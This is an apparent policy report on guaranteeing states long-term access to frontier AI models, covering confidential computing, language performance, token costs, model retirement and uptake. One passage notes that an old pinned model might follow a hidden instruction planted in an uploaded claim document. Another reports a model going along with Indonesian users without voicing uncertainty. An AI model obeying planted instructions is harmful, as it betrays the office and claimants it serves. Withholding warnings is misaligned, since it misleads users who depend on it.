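Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory as well as in storage, and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. Before sending anything, the ministry's software requests remote attestation, a statement signed by the machine's hardware that identifies the software running on it. If the statement matches an approved version, the ministry's software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected part of the chip can decrypt it, and sends it. The provider's administrators can run the machine without being able to read the prompt.

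This could also solve the problem of hidden searches. If the screening software runs inside the protected area, the recipient can insist on a version that its own experts or an auditor have inspected, and attestation will show if the provider changes it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that such techniques can improve both privacy and safety. Apple has run a service on similar principles since 2024 and publishes the software so that outsiders can check it.

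The slowdown from confidential computing seems tolerable. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that it usually slowed language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%. At 7%, the example state would pay an extra $35,000 a day, or about $13 million a year. The slowdown may be different on newer systems that spread a model over many chips. Inspecting the software would add to the cost, and the provider would have to reveal some of how its safeguards work, which could help attackers.

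The provider would still see when the ministry sent requests and roughly how long they were. The ministry could hide spikes in activity by sending dummy requests, but it would have to pay for them. Agents that contact outside services would send data out of the protected area. The recipient would also have to trust the chipmakers, most of which are American, and anyone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025 researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. A provider that wanted or was ordered to read a ministry's prompts would have the physical access it needed.

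A government should therefore keep its most damaging secrets off the provider's machines. For example, it could use an open-weight model on its own computers to prepare for talks with the provider's home government. That model might be a few months behind the frontier, but this would hurt the government less than having the other side read its notes.

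## How well would the model work in the recipient's languages and institutions?

On translated exam questions, leading models now do almost as well in many languages as in English. They do much worse on some questions about particular countries, and AI agents still make more mistakes in other languages than in English. The risk of poor performance is greatest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from, though some have tens of millions of speakers.

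### Translated exams

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages. Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba is 98.5% of its English score, compared with 99.2% in Swahili and Bengali and 99.4% in Hindi. The smaller Haiku 5.5's score in Yoruba is only 87% of its English score, so a state that uses small models to save money may get worse service in its own language.

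Anthropic's best reported Yoruba result in October 2025 was 78.9%, and in June 2026 it reported 80.3%. Both figures came from a different translated test, which may explain some of the jump since then. The new scores also exclude questions that safety filters blocked or the model didn't answer, which were up to 1.7% of the total, slightly more than Fable 5.2's whole shortfall in Yoruba.

For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) hired professional translators to put school maths problems and other tasks into 12 Southeast Asian languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99.2% of the maths problems in English and 96.4% in the eight low-resource languages, which include Lao, Khmer and Ilocano. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, solved 87.6% in English and 38.8% in the low-resource languages. Some models misread the Ilocano word *lawas* ("week") because it means "body" in the related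 language Cebuano.

Writing in a language is harder for a model than answering exam questions in it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by translating text through several languages and back. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93 in high-resource languages and 79 in low-resource ones. The next best model scored 64 in the low-resource languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found that an older generation of models had particular difficulty translating into African languages. A tax office that uses a model to write letters in those languages should test the letters, since a good exam score doesn't show that they will be clear.

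### Longer tasks

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on simulated phone tasks, such as handling email and calendar entries. With three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once on 82.7% of tasks in English and on an average of 73.6% in ten other languages, including French, Hindi and Japanese. The gap grew from 9 points to 17.5 when the agent had to succeed all three times. A benefits office needs this consistency because each claimant gets only one decision.

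A model translated the tasks and introduced errors. In the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions, a request to find calendar events with certain titles became a request about job titles. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 35% of Claude's gap to translation, 10% to the marking and 55% to the model itself. Newer models may do better, but size alone may not close the gap, because it widened among larger versions of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5.

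### Questions written locally

Translated exams can't show whether a model has learned much about the recipient's country. For *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers at a Nigerian university write 100 questions in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health statistics. The team then translated the questions into English and prepared matching ones about Britain and the United States.

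In English, the three strongest models answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so the main problem was missing knowledge.

GPT-5.6 scored 31% in Igbo and 28% in English on the Nigerian questions. If a treaty required only that the model score at least 95% as high in Igbo as in English, GPT-5.6 would pass easily while getting more than two thirds of the answers wrong. The treaty would also need to compare the model's scores on Nigerian questions with its scores on questions about another country.

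Official statistics are unusually hard for a model to recall, but 81 of the Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, and a model connected to that report could probably answer most of them. Afolabi and colleagues also tested their best-performing model on all 54 African countries. It scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. A recipient should test the model with national databases connected, because that is how its ministries would use it.

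### Clinics, schools and courts

Two studies of deployed systems are encouraging, but both concern work in English, so they don't show that the same service would work in Hausa or Swahili. Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 on 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, in a study run jointly by Penda and OpenAI. Clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' own reports showed no clear difference in recovery. In Nigeria, a World Bank study found that six weeks of after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. Teachers guided the sessions, so a chatbot alone may achieve less.

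For some health work, the state may not need a frontier model. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compares translations of crisis messages. In Swahili, Farsi and Bengali, Google's or Microsoft's translation service matched the reference translations more closely than GPT-5.4, Gemini or Claude did.

Experts need to mark legal answers because an answer can cite the right statute but miss an exception. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a useful template, a test for which 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects that include law, with marking criteria for each question. But OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, which would be unfair if money depended on the results. A legal test would also need new answers whenever the law changed.

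Many citizens would rather speak than type. In 2025, Meta released speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. The models are open, so any state can use them without an access guarantee. Meta reported that they got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages. That accuracy may be good enough for routing a phone call, but it is risky for recording a drug dose.

A model can also behave differently across languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises Anthropic research from July in which Claude tended to challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian. In Indonesian, it did what the user asked without mentioning its uncertainty. A clinic in Jakarta could therefore miss a warning that an English-speaking clinic would get, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal this.

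### The token penalty

A model's tokenizer splits the same sentence into more tokens in some languages than in others. The token penalty is the ratio of the two counts:

**token ratio = tokens in the local language ÷ tokens in English, for the same text**

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English for professionally translated news, depending on the tokenizer.

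| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Anthropic (Fable 5.1) | Google (Gemma 3) | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | Not measured | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | Not measured | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | Not measured | 1.34 | 2.63 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | Not measured | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | Not measured | 2.43 | 8.50 |

For the hypothetical state of 10 million people, a ratio of 1.5 raises daily use from 100 billion tokens to 150 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the bill rises from $500,000 to $750,000 a day, an increase of $91 million a year. If the state has reserved only 100 billion tokens a day, it can do two thirds of the work it planned. Answers also take longer because a model writes one token at a time. A reply that takes ten seconds in English takes fifteen.

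The penalty is smaller if officials do some of their work in English, or if the model reasons in English before replying. It can be larger for agents that resend their whole history at every step. Serval simulated such an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs more for prompts above 200,000 tokens. The French version crossed that threshold at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those points, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

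The choice of provider can matter more than any discount. Han and colleagues found that Lao takes nearly seven times as many tokens as English on GPT-5, but 2.3 times as many on Gemini 3 Pro. Somide (2026) calculates in *The African Language Tax* that, with GPT-5's tokenizer, a 128,000-token prompt can hold about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. An Ethiopian court might have to split a case file that an English-speaking court could submit whole.

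A contract has to define the ratio carefully. For Yoruba on GPT-5's tokenizer, Somide gives 1.85 and Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, gives 3.14. Somide compares tokens per word, which leaves out any extra words a language needs to say the same thing. Câmara counts all the tokens in matching articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is closer to what a customer pays for. But the Declaration is legal prose, not everyday language, so the state should measure the ratio on its own letters, forms and case files.

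### Regional models as the outside option

SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, and the version that Han and colleagues tested is built on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. It solved 83.8% of the maths problems in low-resource languages, compared with 83.6% for Gemma 3 at the same size, and did slightly worse than Gemma on summaries in those languages. On these figures, regional tuning added almost nothing, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was well ahead of both models. Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemma and Gemini.

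Latam-GPT, which a Chilean-led coalition launched in February 2026, reportedly cost about $550,000 and builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Câmara argues that such models inherit their tokenizer and most of their knowledge from the original. If so, Spanish text would, relative to English, take about 16% more tokens on Latam-GPT than on GPT-5. Câmara has founded a company that sells an alternative, but the Nigerian results support the point about knowledge. N-ATLaS is a Llama model tuned for Nigerian languages. Its tuning data included about 200,000 Igbo examples, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly in Igbo.

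General open-weight models may therefore be the stronger alternative. Google DeepMind says its Gemma 4 models support over 140 languages. On Somide's measure, Gemma 4 needs 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, compared with 7.4 times for GPT-5. But *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) finds that other open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, need about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, compared with 1.56 times for GPT-4o, so a model that is free to download may still need a lot of computing power.

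A regional project can still be worth its modest cost, because nobody abroad can switch it off and its staff can write tests and judge a provider's work. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less computing than Forethought's draft limit allows, so a recipient could keep such a project without breaking its promise.

### What a provider can improve

Human reviewers can help improve a model's performance in a language even when training on many examples doesn't. In 2023 OpenAI worked with Iceland's government and the language company Miðeind, whose 40 volunteers rated and corrected GPT-4's Icelandic. An earlier attempt to tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had been disappointing. GPT-4 still made mistakes afterwards, but the case shows that a small country can get a provider to work on its language.

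Tests are cheap compared with the service. Han and colleagues paid translators $0.16 a word for the maths problems. At that rate, translating 2,000 tasks of 100 words each would cost $32,000 per language. Hiring local experts to write and check the tasks would cost more. If each task took four hours at $50 an hour, 2,000 tasks would cost $400,000, or about 0.2% of the example state's annual AI bill.

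The token penalty takes longer to fix, because changing a tokenizer means retraining part of the model. Serval trained small experimental tokenizers and found that raising the share of French in their training text from zero to 25% cut the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer reduced the ratio only from 1.56 to 1.43. A provider should therefore include the recipient's languages when it designs its next tokenizer, and adjust the bill for the penalty until then.

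### A commitment the recipient can check

The treaty could include four clauses:

- **Test:** The recipient owns a private test of at least 2,000 tasks in each named language, with an English version of every task. Local experts write the tasks, and an independent tester runs them every quarter.
- **Minimum score:** In each named language, the model scores at least 95% of its English score. On local law, medicine and school subjects, with official documents attached, it scores at least 90% of what it scores on matching tasks about the provider's home country.
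- **Billing:** The provider charges for local-language text as if it were English, and applies the same adjustment to reserved capacity and rate limits.
- **Remedy:** The recipient gets 1% off its bill for local-language work for each point below either minimum. If the model still falls short after a year, the provider pays for another supplier to do the affected work.

Two thousand tasks would be enough to detect a fall from 80% in English to 76% in the local language, which is exactly at the limit of 95% of the English score. The formula used earlier for paired tests gives a minimum of about 1,700. A country with dozens of languages couldn't expect the model to meet this standard in all of them at once. For smaller languages, it could ask the provider to halve the gap with English every year.

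If all the example state's work were in one language with a token ratio of 1.5, the billing clause would save it $91 million a year. At the earlier serving cost of $1.50 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost the provider about $27 million, or more in a shortage. If a model scored 10 points below the minimum, the state would receive a credit of about $18 million a year, which should be enough to make the provider hire reviewers. A poor score in one language shouldn't release the state from its promise not to develop frontier models.

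If the treaty sets a ratio between results in the recipient's language and in English, the provider could meet it by doing worse in English. Serval found that Anthropic's tokenizer splits the same English news into 84,000 tokens, while most others need 52,000 to 54,000. The tokenizer's French-to-English ratio looks ordinary only because its English count is so high. The treaty should fix the English token count at signing and require that the English score not fall when the provider changes models. Blocked and unanswered questions should count as wrong.

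Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Enis and Hopkins (2024) found evidence that Claude 3 Opus had been trained on FLORES-200, a public translation test. The tester should replace half the tasks each year and keep all of them separate from anything the state gives the provider for training. Human markers should check a sample of the results, particularly since Afolabi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 both as one of the models tested and as the judge.

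The recipient has its own reason to cheat, because it gets a discount when the model fails, and it could fill the test with obscure questions. To prevent that, the tester could drop any task that most qualified local professionals get wrong and keep the mix of subjects the same from year to year.

Improving the model's use of a language usually requires the recipient to contribute data, such as corrected letters or recordings of speech. If the provider uses this data only for a national version, the work may have to start again with each new model. Training the main model on it would carry the improvement into later models. The recipient should therefore allow this on the same terms as for its other tuning material, keeping ownership of the data and getting a discount. The recipient should also be free to give the data to regional projects.

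The United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating local-language training data as public infrastructure. Publishing the data would strengthen open-weight models, giving the recipient a better alternative to the agreement, but the provider could then use the data without offering a discount in return. The people whose recordings or letters are in the data should have a say in whether to publish it. They can't fully reverse that decision later, because even if a provider deletes its copy, it can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from the data.

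## How long would the guarantee last, and what happens when a model is retired?

A state that agrees not to build frontier models may have to keep that promise for decades. The access deals signed so far last from one year (Malta) to 27 months (US agencies), and models change much faster than that. Google put four Gemini 4 models on general sale between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to Google Cloud. A long guarantee would have to remain in force through dozens of such changes.

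### How long a model stays in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. It also gives each new model an earliest retirement date, usually one year after release. Fable 5.2, for example, could be retired as early as 9 November 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once it has released the next stable version.

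Cloud resellers set their own retirement dates. Microsoft normally sets a model's date at launch, 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months of service, with six months' notice, for models launched before 7 September 2026. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives either six months' or 45 days' notice, except that GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms. Buying through a reseller has often given customers extra months, but they can't count on that for newer models.

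| Model | Service | Retired or due to retire | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Amazon Bedrock | 8 January 2027 | 17 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google Cloud | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
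| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Microsoft's US government cloud | 14 October 2027 | 30 months |

The last row suggests that a government can get more time. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1's retirement for ordinary customers a full year earlier.

Published notice periods are not very firm, though. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 customers three months' notice, half its minimum for models on general sale, and at least one customer complained on its developer forum. A Google customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why one Google service listed an October retirement for the model while another had announced none. A treaty should set its own dates instead of referring to a provider's web page.

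### Fifteen days' notice for GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After complaints, it restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026).

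Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Many of them valued its manner more than its ability and didn't accept GPT-5.2 as a substitute. Others had told OpenAI they needed more time to move creative work to another model.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI left the API unchanged at the time. So a state that gives its citizens a chat subscription, as Malta does, can expect much less stability than a ministry that uses the API.

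### The same name, a different model

A provider can move customers to a different model without any action on their part. Google offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so software using one may get a different version the next day. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded many customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Customers could refuse automatic upgrades, but their service would then stop when Microsoft retired the old model.

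Version pinning, or naming one dated version in every request, prevents this kind of change until that version is retired. The best-known early evidence for pinning came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. OpenAI shut down both versions in 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test.

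Pinning fixes the weights but not the systems around them. In August 2025 Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers, which made the answers worse even though the model had not changed. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests. New filters can have a similar effect, as they apparently did when Fable 5 returned in July 2026.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's newer models reject changes to temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A benefits office that had set it to zero to make decisions more consistent would have to redesign its software before upgrading. A recipient should therefore run its private test on pinned models every day, and the contract should require notice of any change to filters or settings.

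### Nine months of testing, three months of use

Medical regulators approve a product based on evidence about a particular version, and a major change can require a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved in advance, but this probably wouldn't cover replacing the whole model. Benefits offices and courts also need a stable model, because two people with the same facts should get the same decision, and a tribunal hearing an appeal a year later may want to rerun the original case.

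Cyber defenders have the opposite need, so the same government needs both stable and current models.

Suppose a ministry starts certifying a medical system on the day its model is released, and the work takes nine months:

**months of certified use = service life − months needed to certify**

If the provider retired the model after 12 months, the ministry would get three months of certified use. To keep the service running, it would have to finish a new certification every three months and work on three at once. With an 18-month service life, it would get nine months of use, just long enough to certify one replacement at a time. With a 24-month service life, it would get 15 months of use.

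Sixty days' notice would leave this ministry seven months short, and even OpenAI's six months would leave it three months short. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended that GPT-5 customers move to GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 December. By mid-November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead, with the same deadline. A ministry that had spent those months certifying GPT-5.6 Sol could still have used it, but it was the older model and would probably retire sooner.

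Microsoft names the official replacement for a model only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better one may appear before then. That is sensible for most customers, but Microsoft makes the replacement available for testing in its US government cloud only about 30 days before the old model retires.

For some certified systems, an open-weight model may be the better choice. AWS plans to stop serving DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models on 30 March 2027, but customers can run the same weights elsewhere for as long as they like. The ministry would be using a model a few months behind the frontier, but it would not have to recertify its system because a provider retired the model.

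### Clauses that would help

| Clause | Benefit to the recipient | Weakness | Nearest current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to the current model | Keeps researchers and cyber defenders up to date | Doesn't help a certified system | Customers can usually buy the newest public model |
| Minimum service life | 24 months gives the example ministry 15 months of certified use | The provider may have to run a model that few others want | About 12 months at Anthropic, 18 at Microsoft |
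| Paid extended support | Gives more time to a ministry that is running late | The provider can set a high price | Higher-priced "extended access" on AWS |
| Overlap between versions | 12 months leaves time to certify the replacement | The provider runs both models | About 90 days at Microsoft |
| Testing before a switch | Finds failures before the public does | Useless if the old model retires anyway | Providers recommend testing but keep their deadlines |
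| Automatic renewal | Avoids a sudden end to the service | Can lock in bad terms | None in the published access deals |

The recipient should ask for the current model by default and the right to pin up to three models for 24 months each. The provider should announce the replacement at least 12 months before retiring a pinned model, and keep the old model running for up to 12 more months if the replacement fails the recipient's test. Some failures will be the recipient's own fault, so an independent tester should decide whether the replacement is to blame.

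The replacement also has to run where the recipient needs its data processed. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a developer who had to keep processing in Canada, when Google's recommended replacements appeared to run only elsewhere. Google added Canadian processing for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 9 November, after the old model was due to enter its extended phase. The overlap should start only when the replacement is available under the recipient's existing hosting and data terms.

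### The cost of keeping old models

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and stops researchers from continuing comparative studies. A tribunal also couldn't use a retired model to rerun an old case. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. Storing weights is cheap, but making a model available again would also require chips to run it.

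Suppose certified systems use 10 billion tokens a day, a tenth of the total for the example state of 10 million people. At $5 per million tokens, that work costs $18.3 million a year. Suppose the provider also reserves two racks of 72 chips each for the old model, enough to handle nearly twice the average load. By the earlier estimate, the state's work would need about 78 of those 144 chips whichever model it used, so the added cost of keeping the old model comes from the other 66. At $11 per chip per hour, they cost about $6.4 million a year. A 35% surcharge would cover that, and several states using the same old model could share the cost.

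The state would save money too. If each certification costs $3 million, extending the service life from 12 to 24 months cuts the annual cost from $12 million to $2.4 million. If a surcharge applied only in the second year, the state would still save money at any rate below about 66%. Doubling the price would therefore leave it worse off in this example. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* lists AWS's extended-access price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 for input and $30 for output, twice what the model cost in early 2025. The treaty should cap the surcharge in advance, because a ministry halfway through a certification will accept almost any price.

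Old models also keep old security flaws. A claimant might upload a document containing a hidden instruction that the pinned model would follow but a newer one would ignore. The risk falls mainly on the recipient, because criminals gain little from access to an 18-month-old model when they can usually download a free one that is at least as capable. The provider can add filters without changing the weights, though the recipient should test the filters first in case they block ordinary claims.

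Some flaws will be too serious to handle with a filter, and both Microsoft and OpenAI reserve the right to retire a model quickly in such cases. A treaty should also allow this, but it should require the provider to supply a substitute at the old price. The recipient should also keep a manual procedure for its most important decisions.

A recipient that wants an old model as a backup has to keep using it. AWS warns customers that they may lose access to a retiring model if they don't use it for 15 days. The contract should waive that rule, or the ministry should send a few requests every week.

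### If the provider fails, merges or stops releasing models

A 20-year promise from Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, would last four times as long as the company has existed. American bankruptcy law lets a failing company, with a court's approval, abandon most unfinished contracts. Customers who have licensed software can keep using their copies, but an API customer has no copy. The recipient could also lose money it had paid for future service, so prepayments should go into a separate trust account.

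Weights in escrow would be more useful after a bankruptcy than during a suspension, though the home government would still have to allow their release. A more practical remedy is for the home government to arrange equivalent service from another provider. The recipient can prepare by building software that works with more than one model. Leicht recommends this, along with long-term national framework agreements with several developers. Agencies and companies would then sign their own contracts within each framework.

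A merger can change a company's priorities without ending its service. For example, SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of Grok, in early 2026. It now also rents chips to Grok's rivals. The contract should bind any buyer to the guarantee and let the recipient leave without penalty if the new owner is under a different government.

A provider can also leave part of the market. In March 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would withdraw its Sora 2 video models and the API that served them, and it recommended no replacement. Few governments depend on generated video, but a provider could also withdraw speech recognition or support for a language with few speakers. The guarantee should name both the models and the functions that must continue, such as speech recognition and document reading.

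If all companies stopped releasing new models, the main reason for retiring old ones would disappear. The contract should then keep the last model in service for the rest of the term. Any treaty that banned further training would need an exception for small security fixes, because the recipient might be using that model for a decade.

### Ending the guarantee

If the recipient promises not to develop frontier models for 20 years but the guarantee lasts five, the provider will have much more bargaining power at the first renewal. The recipient will have lost engineers and experience by then, and may have rebuilt its ministries around the service. A treaty could avoid this by renewing the guarantee automatically for as long as the promise applies. Providers could still sign three-year contracts under the treaty, provided their home government had to arrange a successor to each one.

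The price and the permitted lag would need regular adjustment, or automatic renewal could lock either side into bad terms. If the parties can't agree on new terms, the old ones should continue while arbitrators decide.

A government should still be able to leave, but a home government that decides not to renew should give as much notice as the recipient would need to rebuild a serious programme, perhaps five years. The recipient could start training its own models as soon as it receives notice, and would keep its access throughout the notice period. Without this overlap, it would have neither the provider's model nor its own. The UAE's nuclear agreement is a poor example because its ban on enrichment can outlast the American promise to help supply fuel.

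Providers would dislike the overlap because they would be serving a future competitor. They could reasonably keep the ban on using their models' outputs to train a rival and exclude the new programme's staff from the service, but hospitals and tax offices would still have access.

A recipient that leaves by choice has a weaker claim to continued service. Twelve more months would give its ministries time to move to another supplier, and would match the wind-down period in MIRI's draft treaty. For certified systems, the ministry in the example would need nine of those months to certify a replacement, leaving three to spare.

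## Who inside the recipient state would benefit?

A government signs an access guarantee, but ministries, companies, schools and private citizens use the service. The terms partly determine which of them benefit. An API is useful only to organisations that can build software on it, whereas anyone with a phone and a decent connection can use a chat subscription. If only vetted users can access the strongest models, a bank will probably pass the vetting, but a village clinic may never apply.

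### Who uses AI already

Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, and that the gap was widening. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* explains that Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to represent each country. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a computer.

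Guaranteed access would benefit some groups within a state more than others, a difference that national averages hide. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, meaning electricity, an internet connection and a device. Countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. The same is probably true of language minorities within a country.

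AI use is also concentrated where office work is. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Washington, DC used Claude 3.82 times as much as expected for its population, compared with 2.9 times for Canada and 0.2 times for Nigeria. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top ten American states' share of per-capita use had fallen from 40% to 38%, while the top 20 countries' share had risen from 45% to 48%. Claude is popular with programmers, so these figures may exaggerate the concentration. Still, a recipient's capital, with its ministries and universities, would probably account for far more of the country's use than its share of the population.

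Liu and Wang found in a 2024 World Bank paper that users of generative AI were mostly young, educated and male. The gender gap among ChatGPT users has since closed worldwide. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT's own data, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. There could still be a large gap in countries where fewer women own phones. More educated users also sent a larger share of messages about work, about 48% for those with postgraduate education compared with 37% for those without a degree.

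Early users may also benefit more than people who start later. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, an article in The Decoder, reports that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. Selection may explain part of this, since people who get poor results tend to stop using it.

### Enrolment in Malta and Estonia

By 3 November 2026, about 50,000 people had applied for Malta's AI course and about 32,000, or roughly 6% of the population, had completed it, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. About half of them finished in the first seven weeks, when The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) put the total at 15,839, and the rest finished over the next four months or so. Even if all 32,000 chose ChatGPT Plus over the Microsoft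 alternative, their subscriptions would have a retail value of $7.7 million, far less than the $130 million that journalists calculated for the whole country.

The published totals don't show who these people are. But according to the government's *AI for All* page, the scheme is open only to people with an active account for Malta's electronic identity system. The course is also online. Both conditions favour people who are already comfortable with computers, such as students. Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* reports a survey in which more than 91% of students used AI every week. Some of the free subscriptions have presumably gone to people who would have used AI anyway.

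Estonia offered its programme to every upper secondary school at once, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The student app runs on ChatGPT but asks students questions instead of giving them finished essays. By March 2026, about two months after its release, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week. Fewer than one in five of the 20,000 students therefore used it weekly, although OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes ChatGPT Edu as reaching "over 20,000 students". *Tehisaru* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 33 students and teachers in five schools. It found a wide gap between the schools, and in some of them people didn't know how to create an account.

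Teachers have done better so far. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in spring used AI at work. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of a November OpenAI report, teachers estimated they saved 1.8 hours a week, while 182 students gave their app an average of 3.07 out of 5. Both of OpenAI's figures are self-reported, and OpenAI is a supplier. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of what students learn, but OpenAI's report contained no results from it.

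### What trials in poorer countries found

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly gave some an AI business adviser built on GPT-4 and the rest a written business guide. They found no clear average effect on revenues and profits, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%.

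Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they picked different suggestions and carried them out differently. If a strong business earned $1,000 a month and a weak one $500, these effects would widen the gap from $500 to $690, although both owners had the same access.

The after-school tutoring trial in Nigeria had a better result. It took place in Edo State in mid-2024 with 800 first-year senior secondary students, according to Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*. Students gained 0.31 standard deviations overall on a test that combined English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, put the gain on English alone at 0.23. Some of that may come from the extra hours with a teacher, which the comparison group didn't get. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports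 gains at every level of ability, with the largest among girls and among students who started with better marks.

How much students benefit seems to depend heavily on how the chatbot guides them. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than classmates without one in practice sessions, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

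All three trials used GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and there is little newer evidence. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, against 60.5% for a control group. But the comparison covers only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and it scored written plans rather than business profits. A 2026 model would probably give Kenyan shopkeepers better advice than GPT-4 did, but it might not help them as much with choosing between five reasonable suggestions, which was where the weaker businesses went wrong.

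### Help for people who have none

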